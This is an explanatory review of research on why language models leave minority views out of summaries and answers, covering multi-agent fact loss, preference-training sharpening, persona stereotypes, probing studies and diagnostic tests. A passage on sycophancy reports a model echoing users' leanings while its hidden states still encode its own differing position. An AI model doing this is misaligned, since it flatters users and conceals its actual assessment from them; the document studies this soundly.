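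By the end, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's reply, depending on the model, the type of issue and who could read whose replies. GPT-4.1 lost the most. On news stories, it lost 68% of the critical facts when every agent read every other agent's replies, but 19% when the agents went through three rounds without reading each other's. Most of the loss therefore comes from agents reading each other's replies rather than from repeated rewriting.

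The facts that survived were more abstract than those that disappeared. In the council's case, the objection might survive as "concerns about access", which readers could easily take to mean access by car. But the agents may still have access to a fact they stop repeating, and may leave it out on purpose to keep a reply concise. Wan and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge whether the surviving facts together would still give a fair picture of the issue. It judged that they would mislead in 65% of the dilemmas and 58% of the news stories.

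The agents' positions converged as well. In 59% to 76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, so the discussions seem to have drifted partly towards the model's default answer. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve the facts. A summary can therefore report that people disagree and still omit their reasons. Mixing models from three developers worked better, with 40% of critical facts lost, compared with 64% for a mix of OpenAI models.

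### A system that kept dissent

Other evidence shows that AI-written group statements can take minority views into account. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground in groups of up to five people. Participants write their opinions separately, and one model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it by the same process.

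The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly by how many people held them. After the critiques, the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share. Participants endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to that endorsement. Drafting many versions and checking each against every person's opinion may therefore work better than asking a model for one summary.

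The results may not apply to the council's 200 comments. One dissenter in a group of five is 20% of the group, more than three times the share of the twelve objectors, and one opinion out of five is hard for a model to overlook. The system also used a model trained specifically to predict people's rankings, which predicted them better than a larger general-purpose model did. And a statement of common ground doesn't have to list every objection, so all 200 residents could accept one that doesn't mention the path.

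## When no opinions are supplied, does the model lack minority views or fail to voice them?

A model that predicts residents' objections without seeing any comments might leave out step-free access because its training text contained almost nothing about people who depend on step-free routes. Or the text might have contained plenty about them, but mostly written by other people, so that the model encodes a stereotype. Both would be representation failures. The model might instead encode the objection well but still give more common answers nearly every time, which would be a voicing failure.

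There is fairly good evidence that post-training can make models produce a narrower range of answers than they encode. The evidence that the weights lack particular minority views is weaker, mainly because most studies examine only what models write.

### Gaps and stereotypes in training text

Training data have gaps. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), which reviews research on variety in model outputs, cites work showing that the data under-represent many languages and dialects and often leave out non-binary and transgender people. But a group missing from the output may still be present in the data. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) separates gaps in the data from a second process, in which models produce common patterns even more often than those patterns appear in the data. That process could keep a model from expressing a view that its training text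 covered in fair proportion.

Stereotypes can arise even where the data mention a group often. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, point out that web text rarely states who wrote it. A blind person's post about immigration usually doesn't mention blindness, and a text that mentions blind people may well be by someone sighted. A model asked to speak as a blind person may therefore draw on text about blind people rather than text by them.

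### How surveys measure flattening

Many studies use OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) describes the method, in which researchers show a model one question with its answer options and record the probability of each option as the next token. They treat these probabilities as the model's distribution of opinions and compare it with people's answers. In the default setting, the prompt contains only the question, while in the steered setting it first describes a group for the model to emulate (a persona prompt).

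A common score is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps that probability must move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 40% of people strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. A model that always answers "strongly agree" is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1 step away from this distribution. A model that spreads its answers evenly over the four options is half a step away, so it scores better than the model that always gives the most common answer.

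Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found this pattern in a study of five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. It was good at finding the overall majority opinion, but its answers were further from people's answers than random answers were. Gemma-3-27B was also further away than random, while the much smaller OLMo-2-7B came closest to the human answers.

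These scores measure what a model would answer, but it may encode much more than that. A survey prompt calls for one answer, and a model that encodes the full spread of opinion could still put nearly all its probability on the most likely option.

### Personas that all sound alike

Lutz and colleagues also had the models write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. They measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of the responses. Self-descriptions of non-binary personas varied least, and those of men were among the most varied. Descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also varied less than those of the other ethnic groups. They compared the groups with one another but not with real people's self-descriptions, so the results show which groups the models portray with the least variety but not how accurate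 any portrayal is.

Prompt wording made a large difference. The team identified a persona with an explicit label, such as "a Hispanic woman", or with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". They also varied whether the prompt addressed the model directly, described someone in the third person or took the form of an interview. Names and interviews led to fewer stereotyped words in all five models and more variety in most.

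In one extreme case, English prompts gave OLMo-2-32B explicit labels in the third person, and 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas were not in English. When the prompts used names instead, all of the self-descriptions were in English. The same weights produced both results, so they must contain more than the stereotype.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson recruited 3,200 Americans to compare models with real people. For each of 16 groups, they collected 100 answers per question from members. They did the same with four models from 2023, giving each model the group's label. They also asked outsiders to answer as if they belonged to the group. If a model's answers resemble the outsiders' imitations more than the members' answers, the model is probably reproducing an outside view.

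One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today. For each group, the team tested four models on six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Hardly anyone with impaired vision is likely to frame a political opinion that way, and the example is consistent with the model having encoded a stereotype of the group.

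A test with names suggests that the models' weights often contain more than such answers show. When the prompt used a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "Black man", the models' answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. The models had evidently learned something from text by Black writers that the label did not elicit, so the failure is partly one of retrieval. The same test can't be done for blindness, because no name signals it.

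All four models also gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale. Model answers about being non-binary repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, whereas one human participant described using both "he" and "they".

Cross-entropy, the error measure that pretraining minimises, only partly explains this flattening. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the flattening to it because it rewards likely text. But cross-entropy penalises a model by −log of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a model gets the lowest average penalty by matching the frequencies in its data. If 6% of relevant passages mention step-free access, the best prediction is 6%, not zero. Pretraining alone should therefore reproduce the spread of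 views in the training text, along with its biases, and something else must narrow it further.

One of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on data without moralising or safety-related answers, and its responses were also flat. Safety training therefore can't be the only cause. But the model was still fine-tuned for chat, so the result doesn't show that models are this flat straight after pretraining.

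### How preference training sharpens a distribution

Preference training, the part of post-training that uses people's rankings of answers, is a good candidate for the missing cause. A reward model learns to score answers in line with those rankings, and further training changes the language model so that it maximises

E[r(*y*)] − *b* · KL(π ‖ *p*).

Here *y* is an answer, r(*y*) is its reward, *p* is the starting model, π is the new model, and E is the average over the new model's answers. KL, the average of log π(*y*) − log *p*(*y*), measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model, and *b* is the weight of the penalty for moving.

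To find the best π, define

π\*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) · exp(r(*y*)/*b*) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

*b* · log Z − *b* · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is π = π\*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, needs no separate reward model but has the same optimum.

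Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give an example about the best way to reduce income inequality. In an imagined survey, 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Suppose the starting model gives these answers in the same proportions, and the reward for each answer is the logarithm of its popularity. Then exp(r(*y*)/*b*) is popularity raised to the power 1/*b*, and the new model gives each answer in proportion to

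popularity^(1 + 1/*b*).

The table shows how often the model would give each answer, in per cent.

| Penalty weight *b* | Minimum wage | Education and training | Basic income | Lower taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 81 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 98 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set *b* between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the exponent is 11, and the model would mention education and training about once in 70,000 answers.

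The result assumes that the starting model voices views in proportion to their popularity, that each answer contains only one view, and that training reaches the optimum, though real training usually stops short of it. The reward equals log popularity only if raters choose between two answers in proportion to the popularity of their views, so that the minimum wage beats education in 55 ÷ (55 + 20) = 73% of comparisons. In effect, raters would have to favour the answer they agree with, and those who agree with neither would have to split in the same ratio as the rest.

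Many raters would instead prefer an answer that sets out several views, so a model could learn to give lists, which would help minority views. But the formula also applies to lists, so the model would give the most popular list far too often. The officer might then get the same four grounds of objection every time she asked.

Training on ratings can reduce variety even if the raters don't share the majority's opinion. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace much of the loss of variety to typicality bias, a tendency among raters to favour familiar text. Suppose the reward includes a small bonus of *c* · log *p*(*y*) for answers that were already likely under the starting model. Among equally good answers, the new model's probabilities are then proportional to *p*(*y*)^(1 + *c*/*b*). If *c* and *b* are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, which sharpens the distribution as much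 as the middle row of the table. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a better reward model would not help, because a perfect estimate of what raters prefer includes their bias.

The formula never reduces a view's probability to zero, because it multiplies a positive probability by a positive number. Anyone who knew the exponent could recover the original proportions from the sharpened ones. Training can therefore reduce a view's probability almost to zero without erasing the view. But the formula describes output probabilities, not hidden states, so it doesn't show that real training leaves the internal encoding of that view unchanged.

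The formula also helps explain why raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, works poorly. For a one-token answer, a temperature of 4 would exactly undo the sharpening in the bottom row. In longer text, temperature applies to each token separately, so raising it randomises the wording along with the choice of view. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that GPT-4 wrote nonsense at a temperature of 1.4, yet its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

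### Models before and after post-training

Slocum and colleagues tested the theory and a remedy for the sharpening. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into two parts, so developers can set the reward for variety, *a*, separately from the weight on staying close to the starting model, *b*. The optimum becomes proportional to *p*(*y*)^(*b*/*a*) · exp(r(*y*)/*a*). With *b* = 0.1 and *a* = 1, the four views in the example would appear 58%, 19%, 14% and 9% of the time, close to the survey. But they found that quality declined at high values of *a*, and they recommend a compromise. If *a* is only twice *b*, the majority view still appears 99.5% of the time.

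In experiments on Mistral-7B, DPO made the model more overconfident on two multiple-choice tests. Models trained with larger values of *a* were better calibrated than even the starting model (their probabilities matched their accuracy more closely) and about as accurate as the DPO model.

Results on maths problems gave more direct evidence that rarer answers survive training. With 128 attempts per problem, the DPO model solved 48.8% of the hard problems in one set at the normal temperature and 54.1% at a temperature of 1.1. The weights were the same at both temperatures, so the model must have been able to produce some correct solutions that it rarely gave at the normal one. A model trained with the new method solved 58.3%.

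The team also collected 32 responses to each of 60 political statements. The new method gave a wider spread of opinions than DPO at the normal temperature, and its responses remained readable, unlike DPO's at high temperatures. Nobody compared that spread with a real population's, so the model may have voiced more views but not in the proportions that people hold them.

Rios-Sialer cites several other studies in which post-training reduced the variety of a model's concepts, language or creative output. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training that uses example answers instead of preferences, can raise or lower variety toward a target, depending on the model and the data.

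Supervised fine-tuning did greatly reduce variety in *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026). The researchers trained six models to answer the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as people from 14 countries would. Each prompt described a person's country, region, age, sex, education, social class and marital status. "Alignment" measured how close the model's answers were to real people's, and "diversity" measured how much its answers differed between personas from different countries. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and real people's answers scored 37.9 for diversity.

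Overall alignment rose in every model, but diversity fell sharply. The last three columns of the table show alignment for the Nigerian personas that the models matched least well.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Nigerian personas before | After training on all 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
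| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 51.5 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 47.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 44.4 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 50.4 | 42.5 | 38.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop for the Nigerian personas, from 51.52 to 37.59, but three of the six models improved after training on all 14 countries. All six got worse when trained without the American and Australian data, even though the Nigerian data stayed in. Some of the decline may be a selection effect, because these were the lowest-scoring Nigerian personas.

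After training on all 14 countries, five of the six models chose the most common human answer more often than people did. The six models averaged 1.1 to 1.7 different answers per question, compared with 3.6 among people. Sometimes they settled on a less common answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "do not trust very much".

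These results don't show whether the models lost the rarer answers or only stopped giving them. The software always took the most probable answer, so a model split 51 to 49 between two options would look the same as one split 99 to 1. The starting models had already been post-trained, and the study didn't test preference training, so it isn't a test of the sharpening formula.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang suspect that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a smaller part of the network. For every question, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer before and after fine-tuning. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the original neurons were still in the top 100 afterward. They don't present this as proof of a cause. The change also doesn't establish that any information was lost, because different neurons may carry the same information.

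### Training a model to speak for a group

Preference training can also bring out a particular group's opinions. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found this with four models and 13 American groups in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They trained a separate version for each group on pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer was the one most members of that group had chosen, and then tested each version on new questions.

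The table covers questions where the groups' most common answers differed. It shows how often the models chose the target group's most common answer and how often they chose another group's.

| Method | Target group's answer (%) | Another group's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Persona prompt | 30.2 | 28.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7 | 30.3 |
| DPO | 40.6 | 28.0 |

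The persona prompt had almost no effect, but DPO raised the match with the target group. A model's weak response to a label is therefore poor evidence of what further training could achieve. DPO did not raise the match with other groups, which rules out a general shift towards popular answers.

It's unclear how much of this gain came from opinions the models already encoded, because the training supplied between 13,500 and 28,170 pairs per group, and someone's answers to some survey questions help predict their answers to others. The method also treats the most common answer as the group's opinion, so it may leave out minority views within the group. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group.

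### Asking for several answers at once

If a model encodes rarer views but seldom voices them, a different prompt might bring them out without retraining. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a request for five jokes about coffee "and their corresponding probabilities". The software then picks one joke at random, using the probabilities the model wrote. Even if the model always gives its most typical list, that list can contain atypical items.

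Asking for probabilities may not add much to asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and the original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 77.6%. Most of that difference came from the instruction's position, since putting the plain request in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) reduced its coverage to 76.3%. With Llama 8B, coverage was 92.4% for the plain request, 89.3% for the verbalized-sampling prompt and 83.0% for the plain request in the system prompt.

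The officer could therefore ask for thirty possible objections instead of the main ones. If step-free access appears in the list but never in a short answer, the model had some encoding of the objection but failed to voice it. The list doesn't show how many residents hold each view, though, and any probabilities the model writes next to the items are only its estimates.

*Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* similarly argues that models encode much contrarian and heterodox knowledge that ordinary decoding hides. It offers a method for steering generation towards less common content, with examples from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. But an unusual answer isn't necessarily a view that any real group holds, so getting a model to produce more unusual answers doesn't show that it encodes minority opinions accurately.

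### Does the study of autistic communication show a real gap?

Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, conclude that models have a gap in their representation of autistic people that no prompt can fix. They asked models to rewrite 2,120 Reddit sentences twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical (non-autistic) person addressing other neurotypical people. Rewriting affects both versions, so any consistent difference between them should come from the persona.

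Seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters produced 13,274 usable pairs of versions. The neurotypical versions shared slightly more words with the originals, by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two versions were equally close to the originals in meaning. Many of the models produced much the same text for both personas.

This design can't rule out that a model represents a minority view but fails to voice it. Rizvi and colleagues didn't examine hidden states or compare any model with its version from before post-training. For the autistic persona, Mistral NeMo often wrote a heading with nothing after it, although it wrote coherent sentences for the neurotypical one. They infer that the model has no stable internal representation of autistic communication, but a model that had learned to avoid the subject could also leave the section blank.

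The prompts may also have caused some of the results. They included an instruction to save the output in a spreadsheet, and words such as "excel" and "file" turned up in the rewrites. Several models wrote headings or comments about the task instead of a rewritten sentence, so the similarity scores are partly based on that text.

The best evidence of missing knowledge comes from a small comparison with two autistic annotators on 15 sentences. In the sentence "Was autism speak good back in the day", the annotators recognised a reference to the organisation Autism Speaks, but a Mistral model interpreted the sentence as being about the way autistic people talk. But the model may have stored facts about the organisation and failed to connect them with the misspelt name. Asking it directly about Autism Speaks would have helped to show whether it lacked those facts.

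### What researchers have found inside the models

Researchers have rarely probed language models for minority viewpoints. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) notes that earlier probing studies mainly examined grammar and meaning, and much less often cultural attributes such as nationality. A successful probe for nationality would show that the model encodes which country a persona comes from, but not that it encodes the range of opinion in that country.

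*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared hidden states for texts in standard American English with those for the same texts in other dialects. Of the changes that preserved meaning, switching to African American English altered the final hidden states least but led to the lowest accuracy. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models did worse on a dialect simply because they encoded it very differently. However, the comparison averages over all the tokens in a text, so it could miss a small difference that affects the answer.

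The closest evidence on opinions comes from *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), which tested whether a model still encodes its own position when it goes along with the user's. The researchers first established each model's position by making it choose a side, then trained probes on its hidden states to detect whether a user's request leaned towards or away from that side. On public policy questions, the model Ministral followed the user's lean almost perfectly, but a probe could still identify Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%.

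This suggests that a model can keep encoding a position that its answers don't express. But if Ministral's positions mostly fall on one side of politics, some of the probe's success could come from detecting which way the user leans. The position was also the model's own, and the model could state it when made to choose. An opinion that 6% of a town's residents hold is a harder case, because the model may never have formed a distinct encoding of it.

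## How can the cause be identified in a particular case?

To find out why a model left out the step-free path, the officer has to run it again under changed conditions. In research on agents, a person or a model often only reads transcripts of failed sessions and labels what went wrong in each. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that such labels can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite a set of labels in which one supposed cause, a failure to verify work, was also frequent in successful sessions.

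The tests below start with the easiest to run, and most depend on earlier ones. For example, it makes sense to test whether the model found comment 117 only after checking that the model received it.

### Save the exact input

The officer should first save everything the model received when it wrote the summary, including instructions and anything the software added, because this may differ from the file she uploaded. She should then search it for the twelve objections. If they are missing, the model didn't have access to them. She should still add them and repeat the request, since the model might leave them out even when it has them.

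A fair repeat is harder with an agent, whose next step also depends on its files and tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each one using a fixed rule instead of a model to choose actions. Restored copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original session in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. An investigator should therefore rerun the unedited input before changing anything, and check that the original error occurs about as often as before.

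### Copy, move and shorten

If the objections were in the input, the officer next asks the model to copy, word for word, any comment about the route from the bus station to the health centre. An exact copy doesn't show that the model found the text while writing the summary. An accurate paraphrase still shows that the model found the comment when asked, so she should count it separately from a failure to find anything.

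She then moves the twelve objections as a block to the start, middle and end of the file in turn, keeping the other comments in order. If the model copies the objections reliably from only some of these positions, position matters, though it may not be the whole cause.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* used a related test that kept a maths problem in the middle of the input and added a second copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, the extra copy brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. This fits a positional explanation, but repeating the problem also makes it more prominent. Repetition alone helped some models. With both copies in the middle, Kimi k2.5's accuracy rose from 40% to 92%, while Qwen2.5-7B's stayed at 4%.

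The models probably often solved the wrong problem when the right one was in the middle of the input. In the first five models tested, 76% of errors on these problems matched the answer to another problem in the input, compared with 22% of errors on problems at the end.

The next change is to delete only distractors, as Arjmandi did. For a question about the path, the distractors are the other 188 comments. If deleting most of them helps, the reason could be that the file is shorter or that it contains fewer similar comments. To separate the two effects, the officer can replace the deleted comments with neutral text of the same length.

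She then asks the model to recite the relevant comments from the full file, and has it answer from that recitation in a fresh prompt. If the recitation is correct but the model answers correctly only in the fresh prompt, a use failure is likely. A better answer alone is weaker evidence, because this method can also help with short inputs.

### Ask for every position before naming one

All the tests so far mention the path, which tells the model what to look for. The officer therefore also asks, before any summary and without mentioning the path, for a list of every distinct position in the comments, with comment numbers and no limit on length. If the path appears on the list but not in the summary, the model can find the objection unaided. The model may still have missed the objection when it wrote the original summary, because a request for a full list could make it search more thoroughly.

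She waits until then to ask directly whether anyone objected to losing a step-free path. Each request needs a new session because the wording of one question could otherwise help the model answer the next.

Success on a direct question can greatly overstate how reliably a model will use a fact unprompted. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested this with facts about users, such as a pollen allergy. In one session they asked about the fact directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"), and in another they set a task where it mattered, such as planning a spring picnic. Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99% of the facts that users had stated outright, but in the tasks it took into account only about two thirds of the facts it recalled, the highest share among the 16 systems tested.

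In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they replaced direct questions with requests that depended on the same fact, such as a request to write an email to "my gym". Accuracy fell across the memory systems they tested. In systems that search their notes, much of the extra loss came at the search step, because an indirect request gives the system less to search for.

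A model might also say yes to any objection the officer suggests. Feng and colleagues checked for guessing by asking their direct questions without the conversation history, and the models scored below 3%. To check for false yeses, the officer can ask about an objection that nobody raised, such as the loss of a playground, and require a comment number with every yes.

### Sample many times and compare versions

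A single summary is weak evidence of how often a model mentions an objection. If 2 of 10 summaries mention it, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. With 20 of 100, the range narrows to 13–29%. Even if none of 100 summaries mentions it, the true rate could still be 3%, so a long run of omissions doesn't show that the model fails to encode the objection.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to make answers more consistent, because this changes the behaviour under study. A model that mentions the path in 20% of summaries at the normal temperature might never mention it at zero.

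For some open-weight models, the officer could compare versions from before and after post-training. If the earlier version mentions the path more often, post-training probably made the model less likely to mention it, but the weights may still encode the objection. The earlier version may need a different prompt because it has not learned to follow instructions, and the change of prompt could cause the difference.

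*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several safeguards that suit this comparison. It compares two samples from the same model, so any difference between them must be noise. It also tests for equivalence, because failing to detect a change isn't enough to show that nothing changed. This test requires deciding in advance how small a difference counts as no difference.

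### Look inside the model

Open weights also allow tests on hidden states. The officer's technical colleagues could train a probe to detect whether a comment concerns step-free access. If the probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't detect. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of reasoning failure, and it did worse on the hidden states than on a much wider re-encoding of activity at the same layers. The officer's colleagues could also check whether the same kind of probe can detect a common objection, such as parking.

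Even if the probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe reads, so the next step is to intervene. For example, researchers can copy hidden states from a run that mentioned the path into one that didn't, and see whether the path appears. He et al. point out that comparing layers this way is problematic because states copied into a late layer have fewer layers left to act on them. When they blocked attention to a word, they kept every other token's share of attention unchanged, because moving the blocked share to other text could itself have caused errors.

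Switching off retrieval heads has wider effects too. Ma and Okazaki give examples in which models without these heads lost track of names, format requirements and their own reasoning. So a summary getting worse without them doesn't prove that those heads found comment 117.

### What the combined results suggest

No single test identifies a cause, but some combinations of results point to one much more than to the others.

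| Pattern of results | Most likely cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The comment is missing from the saved input, and restoring it fixes the summary | Access failure | The restored copy is easier to find than the original was |
| The model copies the comment but misreads its point, even in a short input | Representation failure | The comment is ambiguous, or the model encodes its point but misuses it |
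| The model copies the comment from short inputs but not from long ones | Retrieval failure | The model finds the comment but copies it badly |
| The model copies the comment from the full file but answers correctly only from the copy | Use failure | The short prompt makes any question easier |
| The model confirms the objection when asked but omits it from both the full list and the summary | Retrieval failure without a cue | The model finds the objection but merges it with another |
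| The full list includes the objection, but most summaries don't | Voicing failure | The summary has no room, or the list request prompts a better search |
| With no comments supplied, the view appears in long lists but almost never in short answers | Voicing failure | The model invents plausible items to fill the list |
| With no comments supplied, the view never appears, even with strong cues or before post-training | Representation failure in the weights | The cues don't match the form in which the model stores the view |

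### Two invented cases

Suppose the officer tests two models on the riverside comments, with 100 runs per test. All the figures in these two cases are invented.

Model A mentions the path in 20% of its summaries. When asked directly, it confirms the path objection in 98% of runs, whether the twelve comments are at the start, middle or end of the input. It almost never confirms the playground objection. The comments were therefore in the input, and the model can encode and find them when a question names the path. Lack of space probably doesn't explain the omission, because ten comments picked at random would include the objection 47% of the time.

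The direct question can't show whether Model A finds the objection unaided, so the next test is to ask it for a full list of positions. If 95% of the lists include the objection, it is mostly lost when the model selects what goes in the summary. This would be a mild voicing failure, since one summary in five still includes the objection. The officer could then have the model write the summary from the list and tell it to keep every item. If only 25% of the lists include the objection, the more likely problem is retrieval without a cue, and she could try smaller batches of comments.

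Model B confirms the objection in 40% of runs when given all 200 comments, and in 97% when given a short file of 20 that contains the twelve objections and eight other comments. The model can therefore recognize the objection and does report it when the file is short. The lower rate with the long file suggests that the model fails to retrieve or use the objection there.

Next, the officer can ask Model B to copy the comments from the long file. If it succeeds in only about 40% of runs, retrieval is the likely problem. She can then replace the 180 extra comments with neutral text of the same length. If Model B now confirms the objection in nearly every run, similar comments were interfering. If the rate stays near 40%, length or position is a better explanation, and she should move the block. But if Model B copies the comments in 95% of runs and still confirms the objection in only 40%, it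 has a use failure, and she should try having it recite the comments before it answers.

The officer does not need to run every test on either model, but should request the summary again after each repair. Even if Model B can now find the objection, it might still leave it out of the summary, as Model A does.

### Compare the same items

The difference between 40% and 97% is too large to be chance, but many real differences are smaller. Suppose researchers place a different uncommon objection in each of 100 consultation files and ask a model about each objection twice, once with it in the middle of the file and once with it at the end. The model confirms 70 of the objections when they are in the middle and 80 when they are at the end (these figures are also invented).

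If the researchers treat the two sets of answers as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 percentage points. A gap of 10 points or more would then occur by chance about 10% of the time. But the same objections appear in both conditions, so the researchers can compare each one with itself. Say the model confirmed 68 in both places, 12 only at the end and 2 only in the middle. If position made no difference, the 14 that changed should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time.

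Miller recommends paired comparisons for this reason. The variance of a difference between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the last term is usually large enough to help, because an item that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. With separate samples, two typical models must differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers reduces that to 2–4 points.

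Repeated runs on the same item can't replace new items. A hundred summaries of one consultation file give a good estimate for that file but little evidence about other consultations. Related questions cause a similar problem. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The Holm correction, which Arjmandi used, compares the smallest p-value with 5% ÷ 10, or 0.5%, the next with 5% ÷ 9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The 1.3% result would fail if it were the smallest of the ten.

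*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* applied an even stricter correction to 27 comparisons between the middle and the end, and only six drops passed. A fall from 98% to 74% on 50 questions did not. An effect that fails a correction may still be real, so it's better to choose a few main tests in advance than to run dozens and correct for them all.

### Why the causes don't have shares that add up

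Several published methods trace a system's errors to particular stages. *MemDoctor* (2026) attributes 34% of one memory system's attributed failures to retrieval, 18% to writing the memory and 10% to updating it, although all of these failures became visible only in the answer. These shares depend heavily on the test. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) attributes 27.2% of errors to retrieval on one set of questions and 3.2% on another.

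Zhu and colleagues' method replaces stages with perfect versions. They first give the model a perfect search of the agent's own notes, then the original passages. The three kinds of error are:

- retrieval error = accuracy with perfect search − ordinary accuracy
- writing error = accuracy with original passages − accuracy with perfect search
- use error = 1 − accuracy with original passages

These always add up to the total error rate, because the middle terms cancel. But the result depends on the order of the replacements, and Zhu and colleagues say it indicates a candidate stage rather than giving "an exact causal decomposition".

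Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases where a system recalled a fact but didn't act on it. They first supplied the conversation that contained the fact, and if that failed, they stated the fact outright. They classed 30.7% of the cases as retrieval failures, 53.0% as comprehension failures and 16.2% as failures to apply the fact. Each case gets only one label, so if the system failed to retrieve a conversation that it would also have misunderstood, the case counts only as a comprehension failure. The method can therefore undercount retrieval failures.

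The problem is worse when causes interact. This table from *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* shows MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy on maths problems in 64,000-token inputs.

| Position of the problem | Other problems with solutions around it | Neutral text around it |
|---|---|---|
| End | 96% | 98% |
| Middle | 8% | 100% |

The score in the worst case is 8%. Moving the problem to the end raises it by 88 points, changing the surrounding text raises it by 92, and doing both raises it by 90. Measured against those 90 points, position would account for 98% of the loss and the surrounding text for 102%. The loss requires both conditions, so removing either one prevents nearly all of it.

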